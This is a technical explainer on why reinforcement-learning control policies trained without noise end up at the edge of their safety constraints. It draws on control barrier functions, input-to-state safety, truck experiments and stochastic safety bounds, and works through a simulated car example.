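# Why control policies trained without noise break safety constraints, and how learned policies adapt

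## The simulated car, its policy and its safety constraint

A control policy is a rule that picks a machine's next action, such as how hard to brake or how far to steer, based on the situation it is in. Engineers can write such rules by hand, or reinforcement learning can find them by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. If the simulator leaves out wind, bumps and worn tyres, the resulting policy tends to pass obstacles as closely as its safety rule permits. On a real road, a small push can then carry the vehicle over the limit. Control theory and machine learning both study how much room a policy needs and how it can learn to keep that room.

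The running example is a small simulated car that has to get from one point on a flat plane to another, with a round obstacle in the way. Chriat and Sun (2023) used it in *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* to compare a policy trained without noise against one that adapted to noise over many training runs.

### The car as a learning problem

The *state* x is everything about the car that affects what happens next. For the simplest car, this is its position (X, Y) and heading θ. An *action* u is what the controller sets at one time step, such as a speed and a turning rate. The *dynamics* are the equations that compute the next state from the current state and action, and the *policy* is the function that maps states to actions.

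After each step the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. Chriat and Sun use R = −d‖x − x_f‖² − s, where x_f is the goal state, d is a positive weight and s is a constant penalty for every time step. With d = 1 and s = 1, a car that already faces the right way receives a reward of −26 per step when it is 5 m from the goal and −2 when it is 1 m away. An *episode* is one run from the start until the simulator stops it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

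This reward contains no term for the obstacle. A detour adds time and distance, and clearance adds no reward. Only a separate constraint is meant to keep the car out of the obstacle.

To improve the policy from episode to episode, Chriat and Sun use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG is an actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks. The actor takes a state x and returns an action, μ(x). The critic takes a state and an action u and estimates the return that follows if the actor chooses every later action, Q(x, u). At each time step, the algorithm adds random exploration noise to the actor's output, executes the result, and stores the state, action, reward r and next state x′ in a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch from the buffer and updates both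 networks. It moves the critic's estimate toward a target, y = r + γQ′(x′, μ′(x′)), which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. (Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the two networks; without them, the target shifts with every update and learning tends to diverge.) It adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. For example, if Q would go up with slightly more steering to the left, the actor's output in that state shifts left.

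DDPG was developed because an older method, the deep Q-network, has to search for the best action at every step, which is impractical when actions are continuous. Dividing the actions into a few settings doesn't help much. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that three settings for each joint of a seven-joint arm already make 2,187 combinations. Their results with DDPG were good but uneven. In a car-racing simulator, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others never learned a sensible one. DDPG is old by the field's standards, but people still use and modify it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes it among the controllers for an underwater pipeline-tracking robot, and *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) changes how it samples from the replay buffer.

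### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Lillicrap and colleagues call DDPG's actor deterministic because it returns one action per state, so the car steers the same way whenever it is in the same state. They allow the environment to be random, so a DDPG policy trained in simulated gusts of wind is still deterministic in this sense.

Chriat and Sun use the word "deterministic" differently. They call their benchmark a "deterministically learned policy" and never define the phrase, but they attribute the policy's failure to noise in the dynamics that it could not take into account. The phrase therefore probably means a policy trained on a noise-free model. That property matters for safety margins, and this report calls such a policy a "nominal policy" from here on. Their noise-adapted policy also comes from DDPG, so both policies return one action per state, but they were trained in different environments.

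DDPG perturbs a nominal policy's actions during training in order to explore, but this prepares the policy for random dynamics less than it seems to. The target y contains μ′(x′), the actor's next action without noise, so the critic values each state as if every later action will be executed exactly as chosen. Exploration supplies data about neighbouring actions, but it doesn't build the chance of being knocked off course into the value of a state. Random dynamics do, because they change x′ itself and the critic averages over the sampled next states. In Chriat and Sun's algorithm, a safety filter also corrects each action *after* the exploration noise is added, so the car doesn't learn the consequences of a collision from exploring either.

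### Two cars that can slide sideways

Chriat and Sun's simpler car is a first-order system, with velocities as inputs. The controller sets a forward speed u₁, a sideways speed u₂ and a turning rate u₃:

dX/dt = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ,  dY/dt = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ,  dθ/dt = u₃.

The sines and cosines only rotate the commanded velocity from the car's frame into the map's frame, so the car can immediately move in any direction, whatever its heading.

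Their second-order car has the same right-hand sides, but now they equal accelerations:

d²X/dt² = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ,  d²Y/dt² = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ,  d²θ/dt² = u₃,

with u₁ and u₂ as forward and sideways acceleration and u₃ as a turning input. This car has momentum. Its state must include its velocities as well as its position and heading, and it keeps rolling when the inputs go to zero. Chriat and Sun therefore add a term −b‖v − v_f‖² to the reward, a penalty on the gap between the car's velocity v and the velocity v_f wanted at the goal, so that the policy also learns to brake.

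Chriat and Sun use the name "Dubins car" loosely for both models. The classical Dubins car, as LaValle (2020) describes it in *Dubins Curves*, moves forward at a constant speed and has steering as its only input, with a limit on how sharply it can turn. It cannot stop, reverse or slide. Suppose such a car has a minimum turning radius ρ of 5 m and drives straight at the centre of an obstacle of radius r = 4 m. To avoid the obstacle, it must begin its hardest turn at least √(r² + 2rρ) ≈ 7.5 m from the centre, which is 3.5 m from the edge. Chriat and Sun's first-order car could drive up to the edge and then move sideways. It can avoid obstacles much more easily than a vehicle with ordinary wheels. If a nominal policy clips the obstacle in this model, limited steering is therefore not the cause, and a clearance that suffices in this model may be too small for a road vehicle.

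### The safety constraint and the barrier condition

The constraint takes the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its edge and negative inside. Chriat and Sun print no formula for h in the car experiments. For a round obstacle the simplest choice is the distance from the car to the obstacle's centre, minus the radius. The value of h is then the clearance in metres, and it is also the margin: what the car has in reserve before it touches. (Sign conventions vary, and some papers write the same requirement as h ≤ 0.)

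A controller chooses actions, so a constraint on the car's position must be converted into a constraint on its actions. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this step to a result by Nagumo from the 1940s, which states that a system starting with h ≥ 0 stays there if and only if h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary. This condition is awkward to use because it doesn't restrict the car until it reaches the boundary. Requiring that h never decrease anywhere would be too strict, since the car could then never get closer to the obstacle than it already is.

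The control barrier function sits between these. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

at every moment, with α a positive constant. (The general version allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. The linear choice is common, and both Chriat and Sun and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) make it.) With α = 1 per second, a car with 4 m of clearance may close in at 4 m/s, a car with 1 m at 1 m/s, and a car at the edge not at all. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so the clearance can shrink toward zero but never gets there. A larger α allows a later and harder slowdown.

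The condition limits how fast the car can approach the obstacle but sets no minimum distance, so a car that always satisfies it can eventually end up a millimetre away. Ames and colleagues consider this permissiveness an advantage because they want the safety condition to interfere with the controller as little as possible.

### One step of the safety filter

The safety filter enforces the barrier condition on a policy that may not respect it. At each time step the policy proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition:

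minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one at every time step. The constraint is linear because the action enters the dynamics linearly. Control papers often call the source of the proposed action the "nominal controller", whether or not it was trained with noise. When there is one constraint and no limit on the inputs, the program has a closed-form solution, which Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) give in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. The solution keeps the proposed action if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise moves it along the gradient of h just far enough to satisfy it.

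In this example, the obstacle is centred at the origin with a radius of 4 m, and α = 1 per second. The first-order car is at (−4, −3) and faces along the X axis. It is 5 m from the obstacle's centre, so h = 1 m. The policy proposes driving straight ahead at 2 m/s, (u₁, u₂, u₃) = (2, 0, 0), and the car would hit the obstacle after 0.68 seconds.

Only the part of the velocity that points toward or away from the centre changes h. The unit vector from the centre to the car is (−0.8, −0.6), so the proposal gives dh/dt = −0.8 × 2 = −1.6 m/s. At h = 1 the limit is −1 m/s, so the car would approach the obstacle 0.6 m/s too fast. The smallest correction is to add 0.6 m/s along the unit vector, which is (−0.48, −0.36). The filtered action is (1.52, −0.36, 0), which makes the car slow down a little and slide to its right, away from the obstacle. This action gives dh/dt = −0.8 × 1.52 + 0.6 × 0.36 = −1.0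 m/s, which meets the limit. A tenth of a second later the clearance is 0.90 m, the permitted closing speed has dropped to 0.90 m/s, and the filter solves the problem again.

The filter corrects the action by moving it exactly to the limit, so any unmodelled push toward the obstacle breaks the barrier condition for that step.

The second-order car's inputs are accelerations, and dh/dt depends only on position and velocity, so the action cannot change dh/dt at the current instant. Chriat and Sun adopt the usual remedy, which is to apply the barrier condition twice. This means defining ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and requiring dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which includes the second derivative of h and therefore depends on the action. The guarantee then holds only if both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0 at the start. In the example above, with α₁ = 1, a second-order car closing at 1.6 m/s with 1 m of clearance has ψ = −0.6, so the guarantee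 does not apply. At that closing speed, the car needs at least 1.6 m of clearance.

Safety in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the car reaches its goal, which is left to the policy. If the first-order car starts at (−5, 0) and heads straight for the centre of the obstacle, the closest permitted action is a slower version of the policy's action. The filter therefore brakes the car to a crawl in front of the obstacle and never steers it round. With a single round obstacle, a slight offset to either side is enough to get the car past, but other cases can be worse. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can create several unwanted resting points, some of which attract nearby states.

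### Noise, shift and faulty sensors

Everything so far assumes that the car moves as its equations predict and that the controller knows where the car is. Either assumption can fail, and each failure causes a different kind of error.

*Dynamics noise* is a random disturbance to the car's motion, such as a gust of wind or a bump in the road, that varies from moment to moment. Chriat and Sun model it as a random term ω added to the equations of motion, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + ω, where f is the motion without any input and g describes how the inputs u affect the motion.

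A *dynamics shift* is a lasting difference between the dynamics in training and in use. On a wet road, for example, the tyres grip less for the whole drive. Because the shift persists, its errors don't average out, which makes it dangerous, but a controller can also in principle measure it and compensate. Alan and colleagues encountered a similar problem on a full-size automated truck, whose brakes did not deliver quite what the simplified model predicted. They treat the mismatch as a bounded disturbance to the input, although much of it comes from the braking system itself.

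*Sensor noise* corrupts the measurement without directly changing the motion. If a positioning error of half a metre makes the car in the worked example appear to be 1.5 m from the obstacle instead of 1 m, the filter permits a closing speed of 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, so the car can approach too fast even without a gust. Chriat and Sun study a problem of this type in a companion paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2023), where the dynamics are exact and the noise is in the constraint. Sensor noise still affects the car's motion indirectly, because a controller that acts on a wrong measurement sends a wrong command.

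Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, build a set of test environments around a similar division. They separate disruptions of what the agent observes, of the action it sends, and of the environment. They divide environment disruptions further into random noise, shifts in the machine's own parameters, and outside changes such as wind or friction. They attribute part of the fragility of existing robust policies to designing each one for a single type of disruption. For example, a policy designed to handle gusts may be unable to handle a bad position estimate.

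Chriat and Sun use "distributional shift" to mean that the disturbance stays random but its statistics move away from those assumed in training, as when a car trained on light gusts drives onto an exposed bridge. The term is narrower than "dynamics shift".

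## How a disturbance or a change in the dynamics uses up the margin

Suppose the first-order car has to travel from 10 m left of the obstacle's centre to 10 m right of it, and the obstacle has a radius of 4 m. The shortest path is 21.6 m long. It runs straight until it just touches the circle, follows the edge for a short arc, then runs straight to the goal. Keeping half a metre away from the obstacle lengthens the path to 22.1 m, and keeping a full metre away lengthens it to 22.6 m. At 2 m/s, a metre of clearance adds about half a second to the trip.

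In a simulator without noise, that half second brings no benefit. A car that passes at 1 mm avoids the obstacle as surely as one that passes at 1 m, so extra clearance only lowers the return. The best path therefore lies on the boundary of the constraint, which optimisation textbooks then call *active*. Chriat and Sun's reward doesn't depend on path length alone, and this changes the best path slightly. For a car with a top speed, though, the best path still touches the obstacle, because if it left a gap, shortening it would raise the return.

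DDPG only approximates the best policy, so a trained car may keep some clearance by accident. Training does not preserve this clearance, and a better-trained policy would tend to keep less.

The safety filter changes the approach slightly. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, a car on the taut-string path first reaches the filter's limit at 1.3 m of clearance. Its clearance h then shrinks as fast as the barrier condition allows, following h = 1.3e^(−t). The car takes about 3.6 more seconds to get round, which leaves it 4 cm from the edge. Those 4 cm are the nominal policy's whole margin. They are a by-product of a cautious choice of α, and with α = 5 the car ends up a few thousandths of a millimetre from the edge.

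### A steady push toward the obstacle

While the constraint is active, the filter holds the car to dh/dt = −αh. Now add a steady crosswind that changes h at a rate of w metres per second, with w negative when the wind blows toward the obstacle. The filter computes its correction from a model without wind, so the car actually moves according to

dh/dt = −αh + w.

The clearance stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at h = w/α. The full solution is h(t) = w/α + (h(0) − w/α)e^(−αt), so the clearance approaches w/α exponentially from any starting value.

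With α = 1 per second and a push toward the obstacle of 0.1 m/s, only a twentieth of the car's speed, h settles at −0.1 m, which means the car ends up 10 cm inside the obstacle. Starting from 1 m of clearance, the car crosses the obstacle's edge after 2.4 seconds.

It stops at 10 cm because the lower bound on dh/dt changes sign at the edge. When h is negative, dh/dt ≥ −αh means that h must increase, so the filter commands a retreat, and at 10 cm the retreat is just fast enough to cancel the wind. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit because the same condition drives a system back after noise or modelling errors force it out of its safe set. This helps when the limit is a following distance or a painted line, but when the limit is a concrete pillar, the system has already hit it.

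Raising α shrinks the error. At α = 5, the same wind puts the car only 2 cm inside. Two things limit how far α can be raised.

Braking is one limit on α. A car that closes in at speed αh must decelerate at α times its current speed. At 2 m/s, that is 2 m/s² for α = 1 and 10 m/s² for α = 5, but ordinary tyres on a dry road manage only roughly 9 m/s².

The other limit is the controller's time step. If the controller updates every T seconds, the car holds its closing speed αh for the whole step and loses αTh of clearance. Once αT exceeds 1, the car can cross the boundary within a single step. At ten updates per second, this is possible for any α above 10.

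*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) treats this delay as a disturbance. Between updates the controller acts on an old state, and the resulting error is at most the system's top rate of change multiplied by the length of the step. In the paper's simulation, a 1,650 kg car with its cruise control set to 22 m/s follows a leader driving at 13.89 m/s. When the car started exactly on the boundary of the safe set, the ordinary filter broke the constraint at every update rate shown. A digital controller therefore needs some margin even when its model is perfect and there is no wind.

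### Input-to-state safety

The constant push is a special case of a more general result. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of disturbance by what happens at the boundary.

A *vanishing* disturbance fades to zero at the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the first-order car drives straight at the obstacle on wheels that are 10% larger than in the model. It approaches at 1.1αh instead of αh, which is too fast, but its speed still falls to zero at the boundary. Xu and colleagues prove that the safe set survives disturbances of this kind if they are small enough near the boundary.

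Wind is a *non-vanishing* disturbance because it does not weaken at the edge of the safe set. The system is then no longer guaranteed to stay in the original safe set. If the disturbance is small enough, the system instead settles into a larger set, and the larger the maximum disturbance, the further this set extends beyond the original. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends both results to constraints that the input affects only through higher derivatives, as in the second-order car.

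The standard name for the second property is *input-to-state safety*. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it for disturbances that add to the input. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, the system must stay where

h ≥ −γ(δ),

with γ an increasing function that is zero when δ is zero. For the linear barrier condition, γ(δ) is the greatest loss in dh/dt divided by α, which gives the 10 cm above. Kolathaya and Ames had a practical motive. Small sensing errors had taken lane-keeping robots over the edge of narrow lanes, and delays had caused collisions between drones. Engineers usually responded by adding a buffer, but they had no method for working out its size.

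An ordinary barrier filter doesn't always have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give a one-variable example, dx/dt = −x + x²u, in which x must stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x decays toward zero, so applying no control is safe. A disturbance of 1 added to the input hardly matters at x = 0.1, but at x = 2 it makes x grow at −2 + 4 = 2 per second. Because the input's effect increases with x², x then grows without limit.

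Their remedy is an extra correction wherever the input has a strong effect on h. In the form that later papers use, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh + a²/ε,

where a is the change in dh/dt per unit of input and ε is a positive tuning constant. A smaller ε means a stronger correction.

A disturbance of size δ can lower dh/dt by at most aδ, so the real system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh + a²/ε − aδ. The sum of the last two terms is smallest at a = εδ/2, where it equals −εδ²/4. Therefore dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4, which guarantees that the system stays where h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

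For the first-order car, a is 1, because each extra metre per second of commanded speed away from the obstacle raises dh/dt by 1 m/s. With the same 0.1 m/s wind, α = 1 and ε = 20, the filter requires an extra 0.05 m/s, and the car settles 5 cm inside the obstacle instead of 10 cm, which is exactly the guaranteed limit. With ε = 10, the extra term cancels the wind and the car settles on the edge. If the wind stops, the same filter keeps the car at least 10 cm from the obstacle. For this car, the robustness term is therefore equivalent to a margin of 1/(εα).

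### The tunable version, in simulation and on a truck

A constant ε applies the same extra caution everywhere, including places where the vehicle is in no danger. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let ε depend on h instead:

ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh).

The correction is strong close to the boundary, where ε is small, and fades further away as ε grows at a rate set by λ. The guarantee has the same form as before, except that the worst value of h, written h\*, now appears on both sides of the equation h\* = −ε₀e^(λh\*)δ²/(4α), which a computer solves numerically.

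In their two-variable example, the system comes to rest at x₁ = 1 without a robustness term. A constant ε of 0.1 limits the excess to 0.225 under a disturbance of up to 3, but according to their equations it also moves the resting point to x₁ = 11. The tunable form, with ε₀ = e^(−2) and λ = 2, limits the excess to about 0.20 and moves the resting point only to x₁ = 1.4.

They then simulated a heavy truck following a vehicle that brakes at up to 8 m/s² from 15 m/s to a standstill. They designed the controller on a simple model and tested it on a detailed one, in which the engine, gearbox and brakes delay every command. Here h is the following distance minus the distance required at the current speeds. The controller without a robustness term avoided a crash but broke the constraint, as did one with a constant ε of 2.5. A constant ε of 1.5 kept h positive, but in steady traffic the truck stayed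 so far back that other drivers would probably have cut in. The tunable version kept h positive without such a large gap.

The real truck was harder to control. In their 2022 experiments, Alan and colleagues drove a class-8 tractor, the heaviest class of US road truck, without a trailer. A person steered while the controller handled speed. To make the runs comparable, they fed the controller a recording of a leader that travels at 16 m/s and then brakes hard. The ordinary barrier filter failed consistently, although it had kept the truck safe in simulation on the simple model. The truck responded late to commands, and the gap between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s². The team designed the robust filter for δ = 4.5 m/s² and tried nine settings, with three runs each:

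| Extra following distance at steady speed (m) | Lowest h in the runs (m) | Guaranteed lowest h (m) | ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 | 3 | 0 |
| 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 | 4 | 0 |
| 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 | 5 | 0 |
| 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
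| 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Five of the nine settings kept h positive. Each of these added at least 4.3 m to the following distance, while the other four each added 3.5 m or less. The planned distance was 25 m, so the truck needed about a sixth more room, regardless of the formula. The constant setting ε₀ = 4 and the tunable setting with ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.25 behaved almost identically on the road.

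The filters differ in their theoretical guarantees. A guarantee that h will stay above −202.5 m is useless for a truck that follows at 25 m. The tunable filter's bound of −7 m is far better, but it still doesn't rule out a collision. The required distance at a standstill is 2 m, so even the tightest bound in the table, −3.80 m, would permit contact. The bound is loose partly because it covers a permanent error of 4.5 m/s², whereas the truck's error was mostly a temporary delay. The evidence that the truck is safe comes from the runs, which cover only one braking manoeuvre.

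### Momentum and wet roads

The truck also has momentum, unlike the first-order car, which stops drifting as soon as a gust stops. As a second-order vehicle, the truck keeps the sideways speed that the gust gave it and has to use some of its acceleration to remove it. The effect of a disturbance also takes longer to show up in the clearance. A steady push of 0.1 m/s² moves the truck 5 cm in one second, 20 cm in two and 80 cm in four, so a controller that waits for the clearance to shrink also has to cancel a growing sideways speed.

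Applying the barrier condition twice with the same constant α gives d²h/dt² + 2α dh/dt + α²h = w while the constraint is active, where w is now an acceleration. The clearance settles at w/α². The brakes limit α at road speed, because a car that closes in exponentially decelerates at α times its speed. From 15 m/s on a dry road, α can't be much above 0.59 per second. A 1% downhill slope adds about 0.1 m/s², so if the model leaves out the slope, the car ends up 0.1/0.59² ≈ 0.29 m past the limit.

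Tyre grip matters much more. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs a distance of

v²/(2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g = 9.81 m/s². Take 0.9 as a value for a dry road and 0.5 for a wet one. From 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs 12.7 m on the dry road and 22.9 m on the wet one.

A nominal policy trained on the dry road learns to brake at the last possible moment, 12.7 m from the obstacle, because braking earlier only adds time. On the wet road, the same policy brakes at the same point, as it learned to, but the car is still moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when it hits the obstacle.

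Clearance alone is therefore a poor measure of the margin for a car with momentum. The margin is the clearance minus the stopping distance. At 15 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, a car has a margin of 2.3 m on the dry road but is 7.9 m short on the wet road, although h is positive and the same in both cases. A fixed buffer doesn't solve this, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The difference between the dry and wet stopping distances is 10.2 m at 15 m/s and 41 m at 30 m/s.

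A wet road affects swerving less than braking. The tightest turn that the tyres can hold has a radius of v²/(μg), which at 15 m/s is 25.5 m on the dry road and 45.9 m on the wet one. By the formula for the classical Dubins car from the previous section, a car driving straight at the centre of the 4 m obstacle must begin to turn 10.8 m from the obstacle's edge in the dry and 15.6 m in the wet. The wet road therefore adds 4.8 m to the swerving distance, compared with 10.2 m to the braking distance. Even so, a policy that waits until 10.8 m to swerve hits the obstacle on the wet road.

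In principle, input-to-state safety covers lost grip. If the controller commands the full dry-road braking of 8.8 m/s² and the wet tyres deliver 4.9, the error is 3.9 m/s², almost the same as the truck's. But the truck's brakes only responded late, while wet tyres can't deliver the missing force at all. The guarantees above assume that the vehicle can carry out any correction the filter computes. On a wet road, a robustness term that commands more braking near the obstacle achieves nothing. It helps only if it starts the braking earlier, while 4.9 m/s² is still enough. A policy can also learn to brake early by training on simulated slippery roads, as discussed in a later section.

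### When a nominal policy survives

A nominal policy doesn't fail under every disturbance. Some disturbances, like the oversized wheels, fade out at the boundary, and others push the car away from the obstacle. A push can also be too small or too brief to cause a failure. With α = 1, a wind of 0.01 m/s would take the car 1 cm over the line, and on the taut-string path the 4 cm left by the filter would cover that. Gusts that keep changing direction partly cancel, and the margin they require depends on how rare violations have to be. The next section covers this case.

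Spare control authority, meaning available force or speed that the vehicle isn't using, allows it to recover. Bahati and colleagues must assume the input can change h everywhere on the boundary, because no correction is possible where it can't. They add the same kind of robustness term as Kolathaya and Ames, and prove that it keeps the system inside the original safe set if updates are fast enough. In their cruise-control simulation, the car with this term stayed safe at update rates where the ordinary filter had failed.

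Having enough control authority doesn't keep a system safe unless the designer reserves it in advance. The first-order car in the crosswind could move at 2 m/s and needed only 0.1 m/s to hold its position, but the filter didn't use that speed until the car had crossed the edge. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves authority by computing a safe set for an artificial disturbance. The control effort set aside for that disturbance can then pull the system back into a slightly smaller set, but the filter certifies fewer states as safe and intervenes more often.

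Clearance can also exist for reasons unrelated to noise. If the straight line from start to goal passes 3 m from the obstacle, the best path has 3 m of margin, and a 0.1 m/s wind during a ten-second drive uses up at most 1 m of it. The filter's gentle approach can also leave clearance. An exponential slowdown from 15 m/s, tuned to the limit of dry tyres, begins 25.5 m from the obstacle, which is twice the dry stopping distance. This happens to be more than the 22.9 m needed on the wet road, so a car that braked fully from that point would stop in time, but on ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it would need 115 m.

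## How large a margin random noise requires

The crosswind in the previous section pushed the car steadily toward the obstacle. With random gusts, the margin the car needs depends on the accepted risk and on how long it drives near the obstacle, so there is no single clearance at which it becomes safe.

Take the first-order car with α = 1 per second and a controller that updates every 0.1 s. While the car follows the filter's limit, its clearance shrinks by a tenth at each step. A gust then shifts it by a random amount w(k), so

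h(k+1) = 0.9 h(k) + w(k).

Suppose w is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m, which corresponds to gusts of about 0.5 m/s that last one step. The effect of each gust fades by a tenth per step while new gusts keep arriving, so the variance v of the clearance settles where v = 0.81v + 0.05². This gives a standard deviation of 0.05/√0.19 ≈ 0.115 m, more than twice that of a single gust.

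The average clearance settles at zero, so in the long run the car is inside the obstacle about half the time. On the taut-string path, the car follows the limit for only about 3.6 seconds and ends with an average clearance of 4 cm. Because the spread is 11.5 cm, the car has a more than one-in-three chance of being inside the obstacle at the end.

To add a margin m, the filter uses h − m in place of h. The clearance then varies around m instead of zero, with the same spread. A Gaussian variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so a per-step violation rate of 1% needs a margin of 2.33 × 0.115 ≈ 0.27 meters.

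A rate of 1% per step is still high for a whole drive. The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is 50% over 50 steps (five seconds). Allowing 0.02% per step keeps the total to at most 1%. That requires a margin of 3.54 standard deviations, or 0.41 m, which delays the car by about a fifth of a second at 2 m/s.

The union bound overstates the risk because violations cluster. With a margin of 0.27 m, a car that is inside the obstacle at one step has about a 54% chance of still being there at the next. Counting only the first step of each cluster lowers the bound from 50% to about 23%. But for the 1% target, this reduces the required margin by only 2 cm, because the tails of a Gaussian fall off quickly. For the same reason, a drive ten times as long needs a margin of only 0.47 m instead of 0.41 m.

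These figures assume that the gusts are Gaussian, independent of each other, zero on average and of known strength. They also assume that the car follows the limit the whole time, that it can always carry out the filter's correction, and that only its position at the update times matters. Some of these assumptions make a large difference:

| Situation | Spread of the clearance (m) | Margin for 1% over 50 steps (m) |
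|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.115 | 0.41 |
| Filter with α = 5 | 0.058 | 0.20 |
| Gusts 20% stronger | 0.138 | 0.49 |
| Gusts that last about a second | 0.354 | 1.25 |

A higher α halves the margin because the filter corrects each gust sooner, though braking and the update rate limit how high α can be. In the last row, each gust has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. The gusts are no stronger, but they cancel each other less, so the car needs three times the margin.

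### Why guarantees name a time limit

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no margin rules out a violation. With a margin of 0.41 m, the chance of a violation is 0.02% at each step, so a car that circled the obstacle forever would eventually hit it.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that unbounded noise drives a system out of any bounded safe set with probability 1 over infinite time, because eventually a single draw is large enough to push it out in one step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an example where this happens quickly. The controller can choose any target position, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even the best choice, aiming for zero, has a 32% chance of failing at each step,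 so the chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%.

This argument holds in general only if the safe set is bounded. A car on an open plane can keep driving away from the obstacle, so the chance of a violation shrinks at every step and the total chance can stay small for ever. A car that must stay in a lane can't keep moving farther from the lane's edges.

In continuous time, noise is usually modeled as Brownian motion, which moves the car only a tiny distance in a tiny time, so a controller that pushes back hard enough near the edge can, in theory, prevent a crossing with certainty. An ordinary barrier condition is not enough to guarantee this, even with a correction for the curvature of h. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) claimed that such a condition guarantees safety with probability 1, and several later papers relied on that result. *Almost-Sure Safety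 Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes it with a particle that has no controller and follows pure Brownian motion, with h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, and the condition requires only that it be at least −h, so the particle satisfies the condition wherever h is positive but still wanders below zero.

So and colleagues also show that ruling out a crossing requires the average speed away from the boundary to grow at least as fast as σ²/(2h) near it, where σ² is the variance that the noise adds per second. A speed that grows like 1/√h also becomes infinite at the boundary, but it grows too slowly to rule out a crossing. For the gusts above, σ² is 0.025 m²/s, so the car would have to move away at 1.25 m/s when it is 1 cm from the obstacle and at 12.5 m/s when it is 1 mm away. A car with a top speed of 2 m/s can't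 do this, and a controller that updates ten times per second would react too late even if the car could. Guarantees for real vehicles therefore cover only a stated number of steps.

### A bound from the average clearance

The Gaussian calculation works because the car's equation is so simple. For more complicated systems, Cosner and colleagues bound the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps using only the average behaviour of h. They assume that h never exceeds some ceiling M, and that from every state x(k) the expected next value satisfies

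E[h(k+1) | x(k)] ≥ q h(k) + δ.

Here q is the fraction of h that the system must keep at each step, which is 0.9 for the car. (They call it α, but α already stands for the barrier constant here.) A positive δ builds in a margin: for the car, a margin m corresponds to δ = (1 − q)m. The theorem also covers the chance that h falls below −γ instead of below zero, as a random counterpart to input-to-state safety. If δ ≥ −γ(1 − q), that chance is at most

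1 − [(h(0) + γ)/(M + γ)] × [(Mq + γ + δ)/(M + γ)]^K.

With γ = δ = 0, this reduces to 1 − q^K h(0)/M.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. Someone who plays fair or unfavourable games, starts with 1 euro and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10 euros. Such a fortune is a nonnegative *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. *Ville's inequality* bounds the chance of its ever reaching a given level by its starting value divided by that level.

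The clearance itself isn't a supermartingale, but for γ = δ = 0 the quantity

W(k) = M q^(−K) − q^(−k) h(k)

is one up to step K. It can't be negative because h is at most M, and the condition on expected h stops it from rising on average. If h drops below zero at any step, W exceeds M q^(−K). Dividing the starting value, M q^(−K) − h(0), by this level gives the bound.

For M = 1, h(0) = 1, q = 0.99 and K = 50, the result is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. This is a weak guarantee for a system that starts as far from danger as possible and must, on average, keep 99% of its clearance at each step.

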